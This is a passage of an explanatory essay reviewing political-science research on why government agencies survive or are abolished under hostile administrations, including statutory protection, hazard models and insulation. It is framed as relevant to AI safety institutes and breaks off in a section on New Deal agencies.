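# Why some government agencies survive hostile administrations, and what this implies for AI safety institutes

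## How government agencies are created, ended and protected

A government agency is a public organisation that carries out tasks politicians have given it, such as inspecting food or forecasting the weather. Most of its staff stay when a new government comes in, but its political leaders change, and an agency that lasts long enough will eventually answer to people who opposed its creation or campaigned on closing it. Some agencies survive almost unchanged, some lose most of their staff, and some are gone within a year or two. Political scientists have tried to explain these differences since the 1970s, mostly with American and British evidence. The question now also applies to AI safety institutes, including the American one, which has been renamed. These are small public bodies that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI models.

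*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the US government's own list of defunct agencies to show that more than half of those created since 1946 no longer existed by the end of 1997. The standard view had long been that agencies hardly ever die. Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that a bureau becomes less likely to die as it ages, and Theodore Lowi made much the same argument in 1979. Lewis explains this belief partly by the fact that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorised it. When an agency closes, its work tends to continue elsewhere under another name, and people who see the work continuing assume that the agency still exists.

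### Who creates an agency, and who can undo it

More than half of the American agencies created between 1946 and 1995 began without Congress passing an ordinary law. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, counted 425 agencies from that period. Congress created 180 of them by statute. Presidents created 43 by executive order, a written directive that needs no vote, and the heads of departments and agencies created 172 by their own orders. The other 30 came from reorganization plans, a shortcut procedure that has since lapsed.

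Whoever holds the power that created an agency can usually end it too. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on the first day in office. A department secretary can move or close an office that an earlier secretary opened. The Administration on Aging, which runs services for older Americans, is an example. According to the United States Government Manual's *History of Agency Organizational Changes* (2020), the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare established it in 1965 to carry out an act of Congress, and later departmental decisions moved it in 1967, 1973, 1991 and 2012. The act gave the work a legal basis but did not stop the department from moving the office.

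Undoing a statute is much harder. It requires a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster (prolonged debate used to block a bill), and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. An agency's defenders can stop the repeal at any one of these points. According to Lewis, statutes also protect agencies by making them better able to build support among the legislators on the committees that oversee and fund them.

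The lifespans fit this account. Howell and Lewis found that agencies created by statute had lasted 17.6 years on average, compared with 12.1 for those created by departmental order and 8.8 for those created by executive order. These averages count agencies that still existed in 1997 only up to that year, so they understate how long agencies last. Some of the extra durability may come from size, since agencies created by statute tend to be bigger. Of the statutory agencies, 71% had their own line in the budget, compared with 58% of the rest.

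Congress can also give an agency a statute after the agency already exists. Republicans had dismissed the idea of the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, as a "juvenile experiment", and John F. Kennedy bypassed Congress and created it by executive order. By the time Congress took up a bill to give it a legal basis, the Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. Howell and Lewis conclude that Congress had little choice by then but to keep funding it.

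### Authorization and appropriation

In the United States, an agency's legal existence and its money come from separate laws. An authorization establishes the agency or permits its funding. An appropriation, which Congress usually passes every year, provides the money. If Congress does nothing, an agency created by a permanent statute continues to exist legally, but it loses its funding when its appropriation runs out.

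Congress can use its control over funding to end agencies it never voted to create. As Howell and Lewis point out, a president can set up an agency alone but cannot fund it alone for long, and an agency that never gets an appropriation eventually closes. Congress uses this power less than one might expect. A new agency has often been running for months before Congress considers its funding, and the federal budget is so large that members can contest only parts of it. Attempts to cut off funds can also face the same obstacles as any other bill, including a presidential veto. In 1992 the House voted to remove funding for the staff salaries of the Council on Competitiveness, a White House body that reviewed regulations, but the Senate restored the money after President George H. W. Bush threatened a veto.

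A hostile president can also target an agency's funding. The president can openly propose a budget of zero and try to persuade Congress to adopt it. The president can also impound funds, which means refusing to spend, or delaying spending, money that Congress has already appropriated.

### The president's lost shortcut

For about half a century, Congress periodically gave presidents temporary "reorganization authority", which made it easier for them to rearrange the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) traces the history of this authority from 1932 to 1984. Under most versions, the president sent Congress a plan to move, merge or sometimes abolish agencies, and the plan took effect unless Congress voted it down. From 1949, either house could reject a plan alone. Even so, a plan's opponents had to put together a majority to stop it,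 whereas in normal lawmaking its supporters would have needed a majority to pass it.

Presidents submitted more than 100 reorganization plans, and most went into effect. Some created large agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. Others ended agencies, even one created by statute. Congress established the National Aeronautics and Space Council by law in 1958, and Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973 abolished it, according to the United States Government Manual. Congress limited what the plans could do, and the limits changed over the years. The 1932 version of the law did not let presidents abolish agencies, but the 1933 version did, except for whole departments. From 1977, no plan could abolish an enforcement function or a program established by statute.

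The shortcut ended because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by a vote of one house; it has to pass a law and present it to the president. In 1984 Congress rewrote the procedure to require both houses to approve a plan. That version expired 53 days after President Reagan signed it, with the Senate out of session, and no president used it. Reagan, George W. Bush and Barack Obama asked for a renewal, but none got one.

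The latest attempt, the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, would revive the authority until the end of 2026, drop the ban on abolishing statutory programs and let a plan abolish an entire department. A House committee approved it by 23 votes to 20, along party lines, according to Government Executive's *Bill to fast track approval of Trump and Musk agency cuts advanced* (2025). If it became law, the Senate could pass each plan by a simple majority, but the bill itself would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Its backers also tried to put it into the 2025 budget reconciliation bill, which cannot be filibustered. Groups representing federal employees fiercely objected to the bill (Government Executive, 2025). In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service still described the authority as inoperative.

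The agencies' opponents and defenders agree that a statute is a serious obstacle to a president without reorganization authority. The office of Senator Lee, who sponsors the Senate version of the bill and wants fewer agencies, warns in a summary that agencies created by Congress will outlast the Trump administration unless Congress acts. Agency heads can still rearrange their own organisations as far as the law allows, and the president can reassign functions that Congress has given to the president personally. Further changes are lawful only with an act of Congress.

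### Parliamentary governments

Much of this protection depends on the American separation of powers. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government normally commands a majority in the legislature. Ministers who want to end a statutory body can usually pass the necessary bill, and they can often close or merge units inside their own departments without one. Passing a bill still takes time and causes them some embarrassment, but an agency's supporters have no separately elected president or Congress through which to resist. Coalition governments may be different, since a partner party can refuse to agree, but there is little evidence on this. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies of agency survival and found that the research deals mainly with independent agencies in countries where one party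 tends to govern alone.

### What counts as an ending

The most complete way to end an agency is to end its work as well. *Abolish, shuffle, repeat*, a commentary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours smaller government, concedes that this is rare. It gives the Works Progress Administration, a 1930s jobs program, as an example. More often, the work moves to another body. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board inside the Department of Transportation to take over the remaining functions. In a merger, an existing organisation absorbs the agency, as the State Department did with the US Information Agency in 1999.

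Renaming an agency is a milder change, though it can come with a new mission. In 1998 the Dutch government renamed its air traffic security body Air Traffic Control Netherlands. Kuipers and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a domestic task towards a European one.

Hollowing out an agency means removing its staff, money or work so that it can do little but still exists in law. The US Department of Education has been moving in this direction. The Trump administration used agreements between agencies to shift some of the department's offices elsewhere. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Former civil servants and union request IG investigation into transfer of Education program* that House Republicans then introduced bills to write those moves into law.

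How many of these five agencies died? It depends on the definition.

| Agency and what happened to it | Organisation and work both gone | Organisation gone, work may continue | Any abolition, merger or renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works Progress Administration: abolished with its work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interstate Commerce Commission: abolished, work moved | No | Yes | Yes |
| US Information Agency: merged into the State Department | No | Yes | Yes |
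| Dutch air traffic body: renamed | No | No | Yes |
| US Department of Education: offices moved out | No | No | No |
| Deaths | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The middle column is the most useful for judging whether an agency survived its enemies. Termination, in this sense, is the end of an agency as an organisation, either by abolition or by a merger in which it loses its name, place and functions, even if its tasks continue elsewhere. Lewis similarly counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed together, but not if it only had a new name or a new location.

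Published death rates vary partly because definitions differ, and partly because the studies cover different countries and periods. In the studies that Kuipers and colleagues compared, the share of agencies that died ranged from 37% to 75%, and the yearly rate from 0.4% to 3.1%. The 75% comes from a study of New Deal agencies over many decades, and works out at about 1% a year. Kuipers and colleagues think the definitions differ too much to pool the results.

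Under all three definitions in the table, a hollowed-out agency with a handful of staff and no work would count as a survivor, so a low death rate does not show that agencies are safe.

### Five supposed protections

Lewis writes that agencies "never escape the politics that created them". The coalition behind an agency goes on defending it, and the opponents who failed to stop it try again when they gain power. Creators know this, and some build in insulation, meaning design features that limit later politicians' control. Other protections come from an agency's history or its line of work. Five come up again and again, and any of them might work against termination and still fail against hollowing out:

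- A statute means that opponents have to pass a new law to abolish the agency, which gives its defenders several chances to block them.
- An independent budget, from fees or another source outside the yearly appropriations, means that legislators cannot starve the agency simply by doing nothing.
- An organised clientele, the groups that benefit from the agency's work, can make closing it costly for politicians who need their votes or support.
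- Bipartisan origin gives members of both parties a stake in the agency, so that a change of government need not put its enemies in charge.
- A security mission makes politicians wary of cuts, because they could take the blame if an attack or disaster followed.

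## What counts of US agencies show

Herbert Kaufman was one of the first people to count agency deaths, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman listed the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Only 27 had gone, about 15% of the 1923 group, or roughly 0.3% a year. Kaufman concluded that agencies are not immortal but usually last a very long time.

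Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. An agency that opened in 1935 and closed in 1945 appears in neither group, so the comparison counts closures of old agencies but misses those of young ones. Kaufman's full list for the two years has 421 agencies. Fewer than 200 of them existed in 1923, so more than half opened later. None of these could have been counted as closures, because they are on the list only if they still existed in 1973.

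A later dataset gives an idea of how many agency closures a comparison of only two years can miss. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, traced 142 independent agencies, meaning ones outside the cabinet departments, from 1933 to 2011. Of the 74 that ended, 42 had opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so a comparison of those two years would miss them all. They include the Civilian Conservation Corps, a Depression-era jobs program (1933–1942), and the wartime Office of Censorship (1941–1945). Kaufman would have missed these agencies anyway, because he counted only agencies inside the departments. Lewis considers this restriction a further source of bias, since there is some evidence that agencies inside departments face a friendlier environment than independent commissions do.

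### Counting from birth

Lewis avoided the snapshot problem by following agencies from the year they opened. He used the United States Government Manual, the official directory of the federal government, to list 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, and recorded when, if ever, each one ended. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's short summary of the research. The error does not affect the statistical results, which use the data on individual agencies rather than the percentage.

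The count depends on what qualifies as a new agency. Lewis treated an agency as new only if both its name and its functions differed from those of any earlier agency, so a new name alone marked neither the end of an agency nor the start of another. The National Archives and Records Service of 1949 counts as new, although it inherited much of its character from an older body. The Social Security Administration does not count as new in 1994, because it kept its name when it became independent.

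He also left out several kinds of organisation altogether:

- bodies that only give advice
- bodies that the United States runs jointly with other countries
- quasi-official bodies such as the Smithsonian Institution
- education and research bodies, such as the National Institute of Mental Health and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory
- support offices that every department has, such as inspectors general
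- programs and offices too small for an entry in the Manual

Leaving out research bodies and very small offices is reasonable in a study of administrative agencies, but it makes the results harder to apply to a small technical body such as an AI safety institute.

The 426 agencies existed for a combined total of about 6,550 years. Dividing 251 deaths by that total gives a death rate of a little under 4% a year. This crude average is more than ten times the rate that Kaufman's figures imply, and somewhat higher than the top of the range in the review by Kuipers and colleagues. Part of the gap from Kaufman comes from differences in the kinds of agencies and the period covered, but much of it must come from including short-lived agencies.

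### From coefficients to yearly risk

To find the important differences that an average hides, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live. He used it to analyze the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency that exists at the start of a year ends during that year.

Each time an agency ended, the model compares its circumstances with those of all the other agencies that had reached the same age and still existed. If the agencies that ended were unusually likely to be facing, say, a president from the other party, that circumstance gets a positive coefficient. Agencies that were still alive in 1997 count as survivors up to the age they had reached. As a formula:

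hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature of the agency or its surroundings, usually 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each b is its coefficient. The model estimates how far each feature raises or lowers the baseline, but not the baseline itself. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the hazard ratio, the number by which the feature multiplies the yearly risk. The coefficient for having a statute is −0.73, and e^(−0.73) is 0.48, so an agency with a statute has about half the risk of one that the executive branch set up alone, other things equal.

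The table shows the same conversion for the main features. The last column is the 95% range that follows from Lewis's standard errors.

| Feature | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | −0.73 | 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Unfriendly president | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Unified government | 0.67 | 1.95 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| War | 0.96 | 2.61 | 1.9 to 3.6 |
| Separate line in the budget | −0.14 | 0.87 | 0.67 to 1.12 |

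Here, an unfriendly president is one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Unified government means one party holds both the presidency and Congress.

Because the ratios multiply, several factors together can make a large difference. An agency without a statute might have a 3% chance of ending this year under a friendly president and divided government. If an unfriendly president takes office, the risk rises to about 5%, and if that president's party also controls Congress, it rises to about 10%. With a statute, the risk in that last case would be a little under 5%. A statute therefore roughly offsets the effect of unified government, but not the combined effect of unified government and an unfriendly president.

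The finding on statutes contradicts Kaufman, who saw no difference between agencies with and without them. Statutory backing is also the only one of the five supposed protections that these numbers test directly. The separate budget line does not test budget independence, because an agency can have its own line in the federal budget and still depend on Congress for all its money every year. Lewis used the line as a rough sign of size, expecting large agencies to be harder to close, and found no clear effect. He also found no clear effect when he used agencies' actual budgets, although that cut the sample to 247 agencies.

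The war result covers the years of the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars. Lewis attributes it to presidents reorganising the government to mobilise, so many of these terminations may have had little to do with hostility. The ratio is for all agencies, so it does not show whether agencies with a security mission are more or less likely than others to survive wartime.

Some smaller results help in reading the table. Agencies that their founders meant to be temporary had about 3.7 times the risk of others, as one would hope. Risk was about 1.5 times as high under Republican presidents as under Democrats, whichever party had founded the agency. And party labels are not doing all the work: when Lewis replaced them with scores for politicians' ideology, a president far from the founding president's views brought 46% more risk than one close to them. ("Far" and "close" here mean one standard deviation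 above and below the average distance.)

### When the other party wins everything

An agency should be most at risk when its founders' opponents control both the White House and Congress. Lewis ran a second version of the model with an extra term for this case, and reports that full turnover raises the hazard rate by 236%. That figure appears to be an arithmetic error, and the correct one depends on the comparison.

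In the second version, the coefficient for an unfriendly president is 0.41, for unified government 0.56 and for the extra term 0.75. These correspond to increases of 51%, 75% and 112%, which add up to 238%, matching the printed figure apart from rounding. But hazard ratios have to be multiplied, like interest over several years, and 1.51 × 1.75 × 2.12 gives 5.6. The coefficient for an unfriendly majority in the House, −0.14, also belongs in the calculation because the House has changed hands too. It is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but including it lowers the ratio to 4.9, an increase of about 385%.

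The ratio of 4.9 compares an agency under the full control of its opponents with one under a divided government in which the founding parties still hold the White House and the House. If the agency instead began under one party's full control and the other party has since taken over completely, government is unified in both periods, so the term for unified government cancels and the ratio is about 2.8. This comparison is closer to what most people would mean by full turnover.

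Lewis also expressed the result as a chance of survival. Agencies that began under one party's unified government and later operated under the other's were about 20% less likely to last ten years, and 25% less likely to last thirty.

### Does risk fall with age?

Downs claims that bureaus become safer as they age because their ties to their beneficiaries grow stronger. If this is the only factor, an agency's risk is highest in its first year and falls from then on. Theories of agency design suggest that the risk instead rises with age, because the coalition that founded the agency is strongest at the start and its protection should weaken as it breaks up.

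Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that neither is right. In their model, a politician sets up an agency without knowing how well it will turn out. The agency may then fail, by botching a task everyone wanted done, or defect, by acting against the politician's wishes. Politicians rarely see such events. Newspapers don't report an agency's routine work, and constituents hardly ever write in to praise it. The model treats both failures and defections as Poisson processes, the standard description of rare events that happen at random but at a steady average rate. Each agency has its own rate, and the politician has to infer from experience whether the agency is a bad one.

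The politician keeps a running total of the losses so far, Z(t), and sets it against what an average agency would have cost over the same time, k × t. The difference, apart from a fixed starting value, is

S(t) = Z(t) − k × t

The best policy is to close the agency the first time S(t) crosses a threshold equal to the cost of closing the agency plus an allowance for the value of waiting. Waiting has value because closing an agency is practically irreversible, so a politician who is only slightly unhappy does better to wait.

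As a result, the risk of termination rises and then falls as agencies age. It starts near zero because hardly any new agency has had time to accumulate enough bad news to be terminated. It rises as more of the bad agencies reach that threshold. It then falls, even if no agency improves or gains supporters, because most of the bad agencies are gone and some of the good ones will never reach the threshold.

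To test the prediction, Carpenter and Lewis reused the data from 2002, after making some corrections and dropping two courts and the agencies that were temporary by design. That left 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. The age at which an agency is most at risk of ending depends on the method used. A smoothed graph of the raw data peaks at about five years, with a second bump at 28 years that may only reflect how few agencies lived that long. Two models that assume a smooth curve put the peak between years five and twelve. A model that estimates the risk separately for each year of age finds it highest in years two and five, with estimates too close to tell which is higher. The article's summary gives the peak as five years, but its conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate, so "near year five" is a fair but loose reading.

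Downs was probably wrong about an agency's first few years and roughly right about the decades after them. The year-by-year estimates put the odds of an agency ending in its fifth year at about twice those in its first, but the test statistic for that difference is 2.71, and chance alone would produce a value that high about one time in ten. The evidence for the later decline is stronger, because the risk in years 9, 10, 13, 14 and 16 is clearly below the risk in year 5. The estimates still vary a lot from year to year, though, and the one for year 19 is as high as any before it.

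Even where he was right, his explanation may be wrong or incomplete. The curve would fall if agencies built up defenders over time, but it would also fall if the weak ones died first. Carpenter and Lewis concede that the two older theories combined would produce the same hump as their own, with the founding coalition decaying for some years before new supporters replace it. They accounted for changes of party control, so the founders losing an election cannot fully explain the hump. But they could not test whether agencies die because they become expensive after a few years.

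### Deficits and divided government

The model's threshold includes the cost of closing an agency, so anything that makes closing harder should help agencies survive. According to Carpenter and Lewis, a budget deficit does this. Severance pay, relocation, and concessions to legislators whose votes the plan needs all come before any savings. Those savings are often small because the work continues elsewhere, although politicians who close agencies nearly always say they are saving money. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that most of its programs would continue regardless. She cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that Reagan's earlier proposals would have saved only $3.5 million.

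The data partly support the prediction. Each additional $100 billion of surplus, in 1995 dollars, is associated with a roughly 50% higher risk of termination, and each additional $100 billion of deficit with a correspondingly lower risk. But this may be because governments with money to spend create large new agencies and fold old ones into them, as happened when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four law enforcement bodies. To test this, Carpenter and Lewis added the number of new agencies in each year to their models. In the Cox model, the effect of the surplus then shrank to a quarter of its size and lost statistical significance. In the other two models, it shrank less and stayed at or near the edge of significance. The result is suggestive at best, and it does not support the common belief that deficits endanger agencies.

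Divided government works the same way in the model, because a president and Congress from different parties have to bargain before they can close an agency. The evidence for this effect is better. The risk of closure was over 60% higher under unified government than under divided government, somewhat less than the doubling in the 2002 analysis, and the difference barely changed when the researchers controlled for the number of new agencies. The effect kept its direction when they used ideology scores instead of party, but it was no longer statistically significant.

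Both studies use nearly the same agencies over the same 52 years, so they are not independent confirmations. A peculiarity of that period would show up in both.

### Extending the record to 2011

Boin and colleagues' study of 142 independent agencies provides a partial check, covering a period that starts earlier and ends later. In both studies, agencies created by statute had the lowest risk. Boin and colleagues ranked agencies by legal origin, from strongest to weakest: act of Congress, reorganization plan, executive order, departmental order. Each step down multiplied the risk by 1.57. The order of the last two is debatable, since Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies created by departmental order had about two-thirds the risk of those created by executive order.

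Size matters more in the newer data. Agencies with budgets in the bottom quarter had about 3.3 times the risk of the rest. That does not strictly contradict the 2002 result, because the earlier measure was whether an agency had its own budget line, and even a tiny agency can have one.

Two other results do conflict. War had no clear effect on independent agencies, with a hazard ratio of 0.91. In a robustness check that the article does not discuss, an unfriendly president had a hazard ratio of 0.42, which, taken at face value, means an agency was less than half as likely to end under the other party's president as under its own.

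The most likely explanation is the New Deal and the Second World War. Democrats held the presidency continuously from March 1933 to January 1953, and they opened and closed many agencies to deal with the Depression and the war. By the dates in Boin and colleagues' list, 28 of the 74 deaths were of agencies that began and ended within that period. Each counts as a death under a friendly president, and hardly any of them are in the data that begin in 1946. The restriction to independent agencies could also matter, because their founders often meant to keep them out of a president's reach, though this may not work. For now, the finding that an unfriendly president raises the risk by two-thirds applies only to a broad set of agencies between 1946 and 1997.

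Boin and colleagues mainly examined whether agencies can save themselves by adapting. They tracked changes in agencies' mission statements and compared their timing with that of changes in the law. Agencies that altered their missions in the two years before Congress or the president intervened had about four times the usual risk of termination. Those that changed afterwards had a lower risk. The researchers suggest that an early change draws political attention to an agency and makes it look troubled. It is equally possible that agencies already in trouble are more likely to rewrite their missions early. Early changes were also rare, occurring in about 1% of agency-years.

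Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018) used the same 142 agencies to study crowding in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*. The idea comes from research on businesses. A government's budget and attention can support only so many agencies, just as a neighbourhood can support only so many restaurants. They found that the number of agencies affects survival. They also judged that, after all this research, no single factor or set of factors explains why some agencies last.

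The extension says less about recent decades than its end date suggests. Only five of the 74 deaths came after 1997.

### What the counts leave out

None of these studies shows what causes an agency to end. Congress is more likely to pass a statute for an agency with broad support, and that support may also keep the agency alive later, so the support rather than the statute could account for part of the halving of risk. The researchers could adjust for party control, war and a rough measure of size, but not for how well an agency performed or how strong its defenders were. Carpenter and Lewis considered measuring interest-group support but decided it would be too much work, because the data cover thousands of agency-years and the groups change over time. The counts therefore do not measure organised clientele, on which Downs's whole argument depends.

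The measure of hostility is also crude. A Republican president counts as unfriendly to an agency that began under a Democrat, even if the president likes the agency or has never heard of it. Mixing these cases with presidents who wanted an agency gone probably makes hostility look less dangerous than it is.

The counts don't capture hollowing out, because a hollowed-out agency still counts as alive. Carpenter and Lewis defended this omission on the grounds that such cases were rare, that deep budget cuts often came shortly before an agency formally ended, and that the same theory would probably cover both. They were describing the period before 1998, and hollowing out may be more common now.

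For much of the period after 1946, presidents could use reorganization plans to abolish even some statutory agencies, but they no longer can. A statute may therefore reduce the risk of formal abolition more today than the ratio of 0.48 indicates.

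## Whether agencies designed to resist presidents last longer

A statute makes an agency harder to abolish, but a new president can still appoint a hostile head, propose a smaller budget or order a change of policy. Legislators who worry about this can add further protections. They can give an agency's leaders fixed terms, reserve some seats for the other party, or keep the president's budget office from reviewing its budget request. The National Transportation Safety Board and the Federal Election Commission are two examples of agencies with protections of this kind. Lewis's 2003 book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* examines why politicians insulate agencies in this way. Political scientists also call this "hardwiring", and they have two main theories of it.

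### Fear of losing power, and distrust between partners

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in a 1989 chapter that coalitions design agencies to resist presidents because they fear losing power. A coalition that wins today may lose the next election, and its opponents will then inherit the agency it built, so it gives up some of its own control to keep control from them. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived summary by graduate students, Moe traced these choices to interest groups more than to politicians. The winning group may want a detailed law that fixes the agency's mandate and procedures, professional staff who will resist interference, and as few political appointees as possible.

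Rigid rules that stop opponents from redirecting an agency also constrain its supporters. The agency's opponents usually have enough votes to demand a say in its design too. They want it to work badly, so they ask for appeals, delays and ways for politicians to intervene. One of Moe's cases is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety. Labor added awkward rules to force the agency to act, and business secured a fragmented structure. Moe concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

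*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) treats agency design as a bargain rather than one side's victory. The House, the Senate and the president might all prefer a new policy to the current one and still fail to agree on it, because each expects the others to pull the agency their way afterwards. Promises not to do so are hard to believe unless the law itself limits what anyone can do with the agency. The paper therefore describes an agency's structure and procedures as an advance agreement that limits later opportunism by legislators and the president alike. Its opening example is a 1977 revision of the Clean Air Act, in which Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record and explain its decisions more clearly.

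Writing as McNollgast, the same three authors distinguished two dangers in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999). In agency drift, officials depart from the original deal on their own. In political drift, a later politician pushes them away from it. Political drift is hard to correct because the politician responsible may also be able to block a new law.

Their main case is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which still sets the basic rules for how federal agencies make decisions. President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed an earlier bill to impose procedures on the New Deal agencies in 1940. Democrats in Congress supported a similar law in 1946, when Roosevelt was dead and they expected to lose the presidency. They also trusted the courts more, because 13 years of Democratic presidents had changed the judiciary. The act gave affected groups more rights to take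 part in agency decisions and made it easier for courts to overturn those decisions. This would make it slow and difficult for a Republican administration to undo New Deal policies.

This example fits Moe's theory at least as well as McNollgast's, since the Democrats acted because they expected to lose. The two theories overlap a lot, and McNollgast credit Moe with the point that organised groups demand this kind of protection.

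Groups that benefit from a program have a financial reason to demand that it be insulated from presidents. Murray Horn argued in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995) that groups value a benefit partly by how long they expect it to last. If a program worth $1 million a year to an industry has a 10% chance of ending each year, the industry can expect about $10 million in total, ignoring interest. If insulation cuts that chance to 5%, the expected total doubles to $20 million. Legislators who can offer durable benefits can therefore expect more political support in return.

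### Why doesn't the next majority repeal the protection?

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, pointed out a problem with both theories, which is that insulation could fail in the situation it was meant for. Politicians insulate agencies because they may lose the next election, but if they lose it badly enough, the winners can pass a new law and remove the insulation.

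Agencies survive partly because passing laws is difficult in the United States, even for a party that has just won an election. Lewis did not think this explanation was enough, since his earlier work had found that changes of party control considerably raise the rate at which agencies are terminated. Insulated agencies must have some other advantage if they are to last.

His explanation is that they stay closer to what Congress wants. In his account, Congress closes an agency only if its dislike of the agency's policies outweighs the drawbacks of closing it. Those drawbacks are large, so an agency can stray some way from Congress's preferences and still be safe. An ordinary agency follows the president, who may take it too far, either by misjudging Congress or by hoping that Congress isn't paying attention. An agency that the president cannot easily direct is less likely to stray that far.

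This works even if the agency is also insulated from Congress, because its policies stay close to what the Congress that created it wanted. Ideology scores show that the views of the median member of Congress change slowly, while those of presidents swing back and forth, so an agency that keeps its original policies is usually closer to the current Congress than one that follows the current president.

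Insulation from the president protects an agency less if Congress itself turns against it. Lewis acknowledged that some insulated agencies have been abolished, including the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995.

Insulation also depends on American institutions. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994 that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems, where repeal is easier, rely on other methods, such as paying out benefits early, spreading them widely and organising the people who receive them. De Figueiredo (1997) objected that theories of insulation leave out how much groups differ in their electoral prospects. By Lewis's account, de Figueiredo concluded in the published version of that work that where few actors can block a law, parties that often alternate in power tend to cooperate instead of insulating agencies.

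### Five protections tested

To test whether insulated agencies last longer, Lewis used a slightly revised version of his data on agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He recorded five protections, each of which limits one of the president's powers. The main model estimates how long agencies live, where the 2002 study had estimated their yearly risk:

ln(lifetime) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + random error

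The coefficient for a statute is 0.49, which multiplies an agency's expected lifetime by e^0.49, or about 1.6. If half the agencies without a statute were gone after 10 years, half of otherwise similar agencies with a statute would be gone after about 16 years.

The table gives the multipliers, with 95% ranges calculated from Lewis's standard errors. The last column comes from a second model, which estimates yearly risk and also accounts for changes over time, such as a new party in the White House.

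| Protection | Presidential power it limits | Lifetime multiplied by | 95% range | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | Acting without Congress | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 0.54 |
| Exempt from reorganization plans | Merging or abolishing agencies | 11.6 | 2.6 to 52 | 0.10 |
| Outside normal budget review | Controlling budget requests | 4.1 | 1.5 to 11 | 0.30 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | Firing them | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 | 0.63 |
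| Party balance among leaders | Choosing whom to appoint | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9.4 | 0.46 |

All five estimates point towards longer lives for agencies designed to resist presidents. From these estimates, Lewis calculated that agencies outside normal budget review had close to a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20% for other agencies. The chance was about 35% for agencies with fixed terms and 25% for those without, and party balance more than doubled it.

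Lewis reports that agencies created by statute are 10 to 15 percentage points more likely than other agencies to survive fifteen years, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive fifty. The second figure seems too high. With the published coefficient, the gap cannot exceed about 14 points at any age unless the simulations also changed other features of the agencies.

The two largest multipliers are hard to interpret. Only one of the agencies exempt from reorganization plans ended, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and Lewis advises caution about that estimate. Cabinet departments were all exempt, and they would probably have lasted a long time anyway. The agencies outside normal budget review are a mixed group of 39, including Congress's own research offices, government corporations such as Amtrak, and several regulators. Lewis did not know when each gained this status. An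 agency that lasts for decades has more chances to gain it, so long life may explain some of the insulation.

Fixed terms and party balance matter most for Lewis's theory because they do little to obstruct closure. If they help agencies last longer, a likely reason is that they keep policy where Congress wants it. The other three protections make an agency harder for a president to close, so they could help it survive even if Congress cared nothing about its policies.

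The evidence that fixed terms and party balance help agencies last is modest. The estimate for fixed terms is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and its range includes no effect. Lewis also cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments in about two years on average, despite its members' fixed terms. Supreme Court rulings since 2020 have also weakened protection against removal. The estimate for party balance is stronger but comes from only 23 agencies. Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed without testing that the policies of insulated agencies are closer to what Congress wants.

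Other things equal, agencies run by multi-member commissions lasted about half as long as agencies with a single head. Fixed terms alone did not make up the difference, but fixed terms and party balance together did. According to the model, a commission with both would last about 2.5 times as long as an ordinary agency with neither.

Politics might also explain both why an agency was insulated and why it lasted. Horn argued that certain kinds of work, such as regulation, lead legislators to choose certain kinds of agency. Lewis therefore controlled for the type of work and for whether government was divided when the agency began. Regulatory agencies lived longer, with a 48% chance of reaching fifty years compared with 25% for other agencies, but the effects of insulation remained. As in the earlier studies, he had no measure of clientele support, so he could not rule out a political explanation.

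### The New Deal agencies

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) tested these ideas on the 63 federal organisations that began between 1933 and 1936, only 16 of which still existed in 2007. All 63 started under the same president, during the same crisis and with the same party controlling Congress, so differences in their founding politics are less likely to distort the results.

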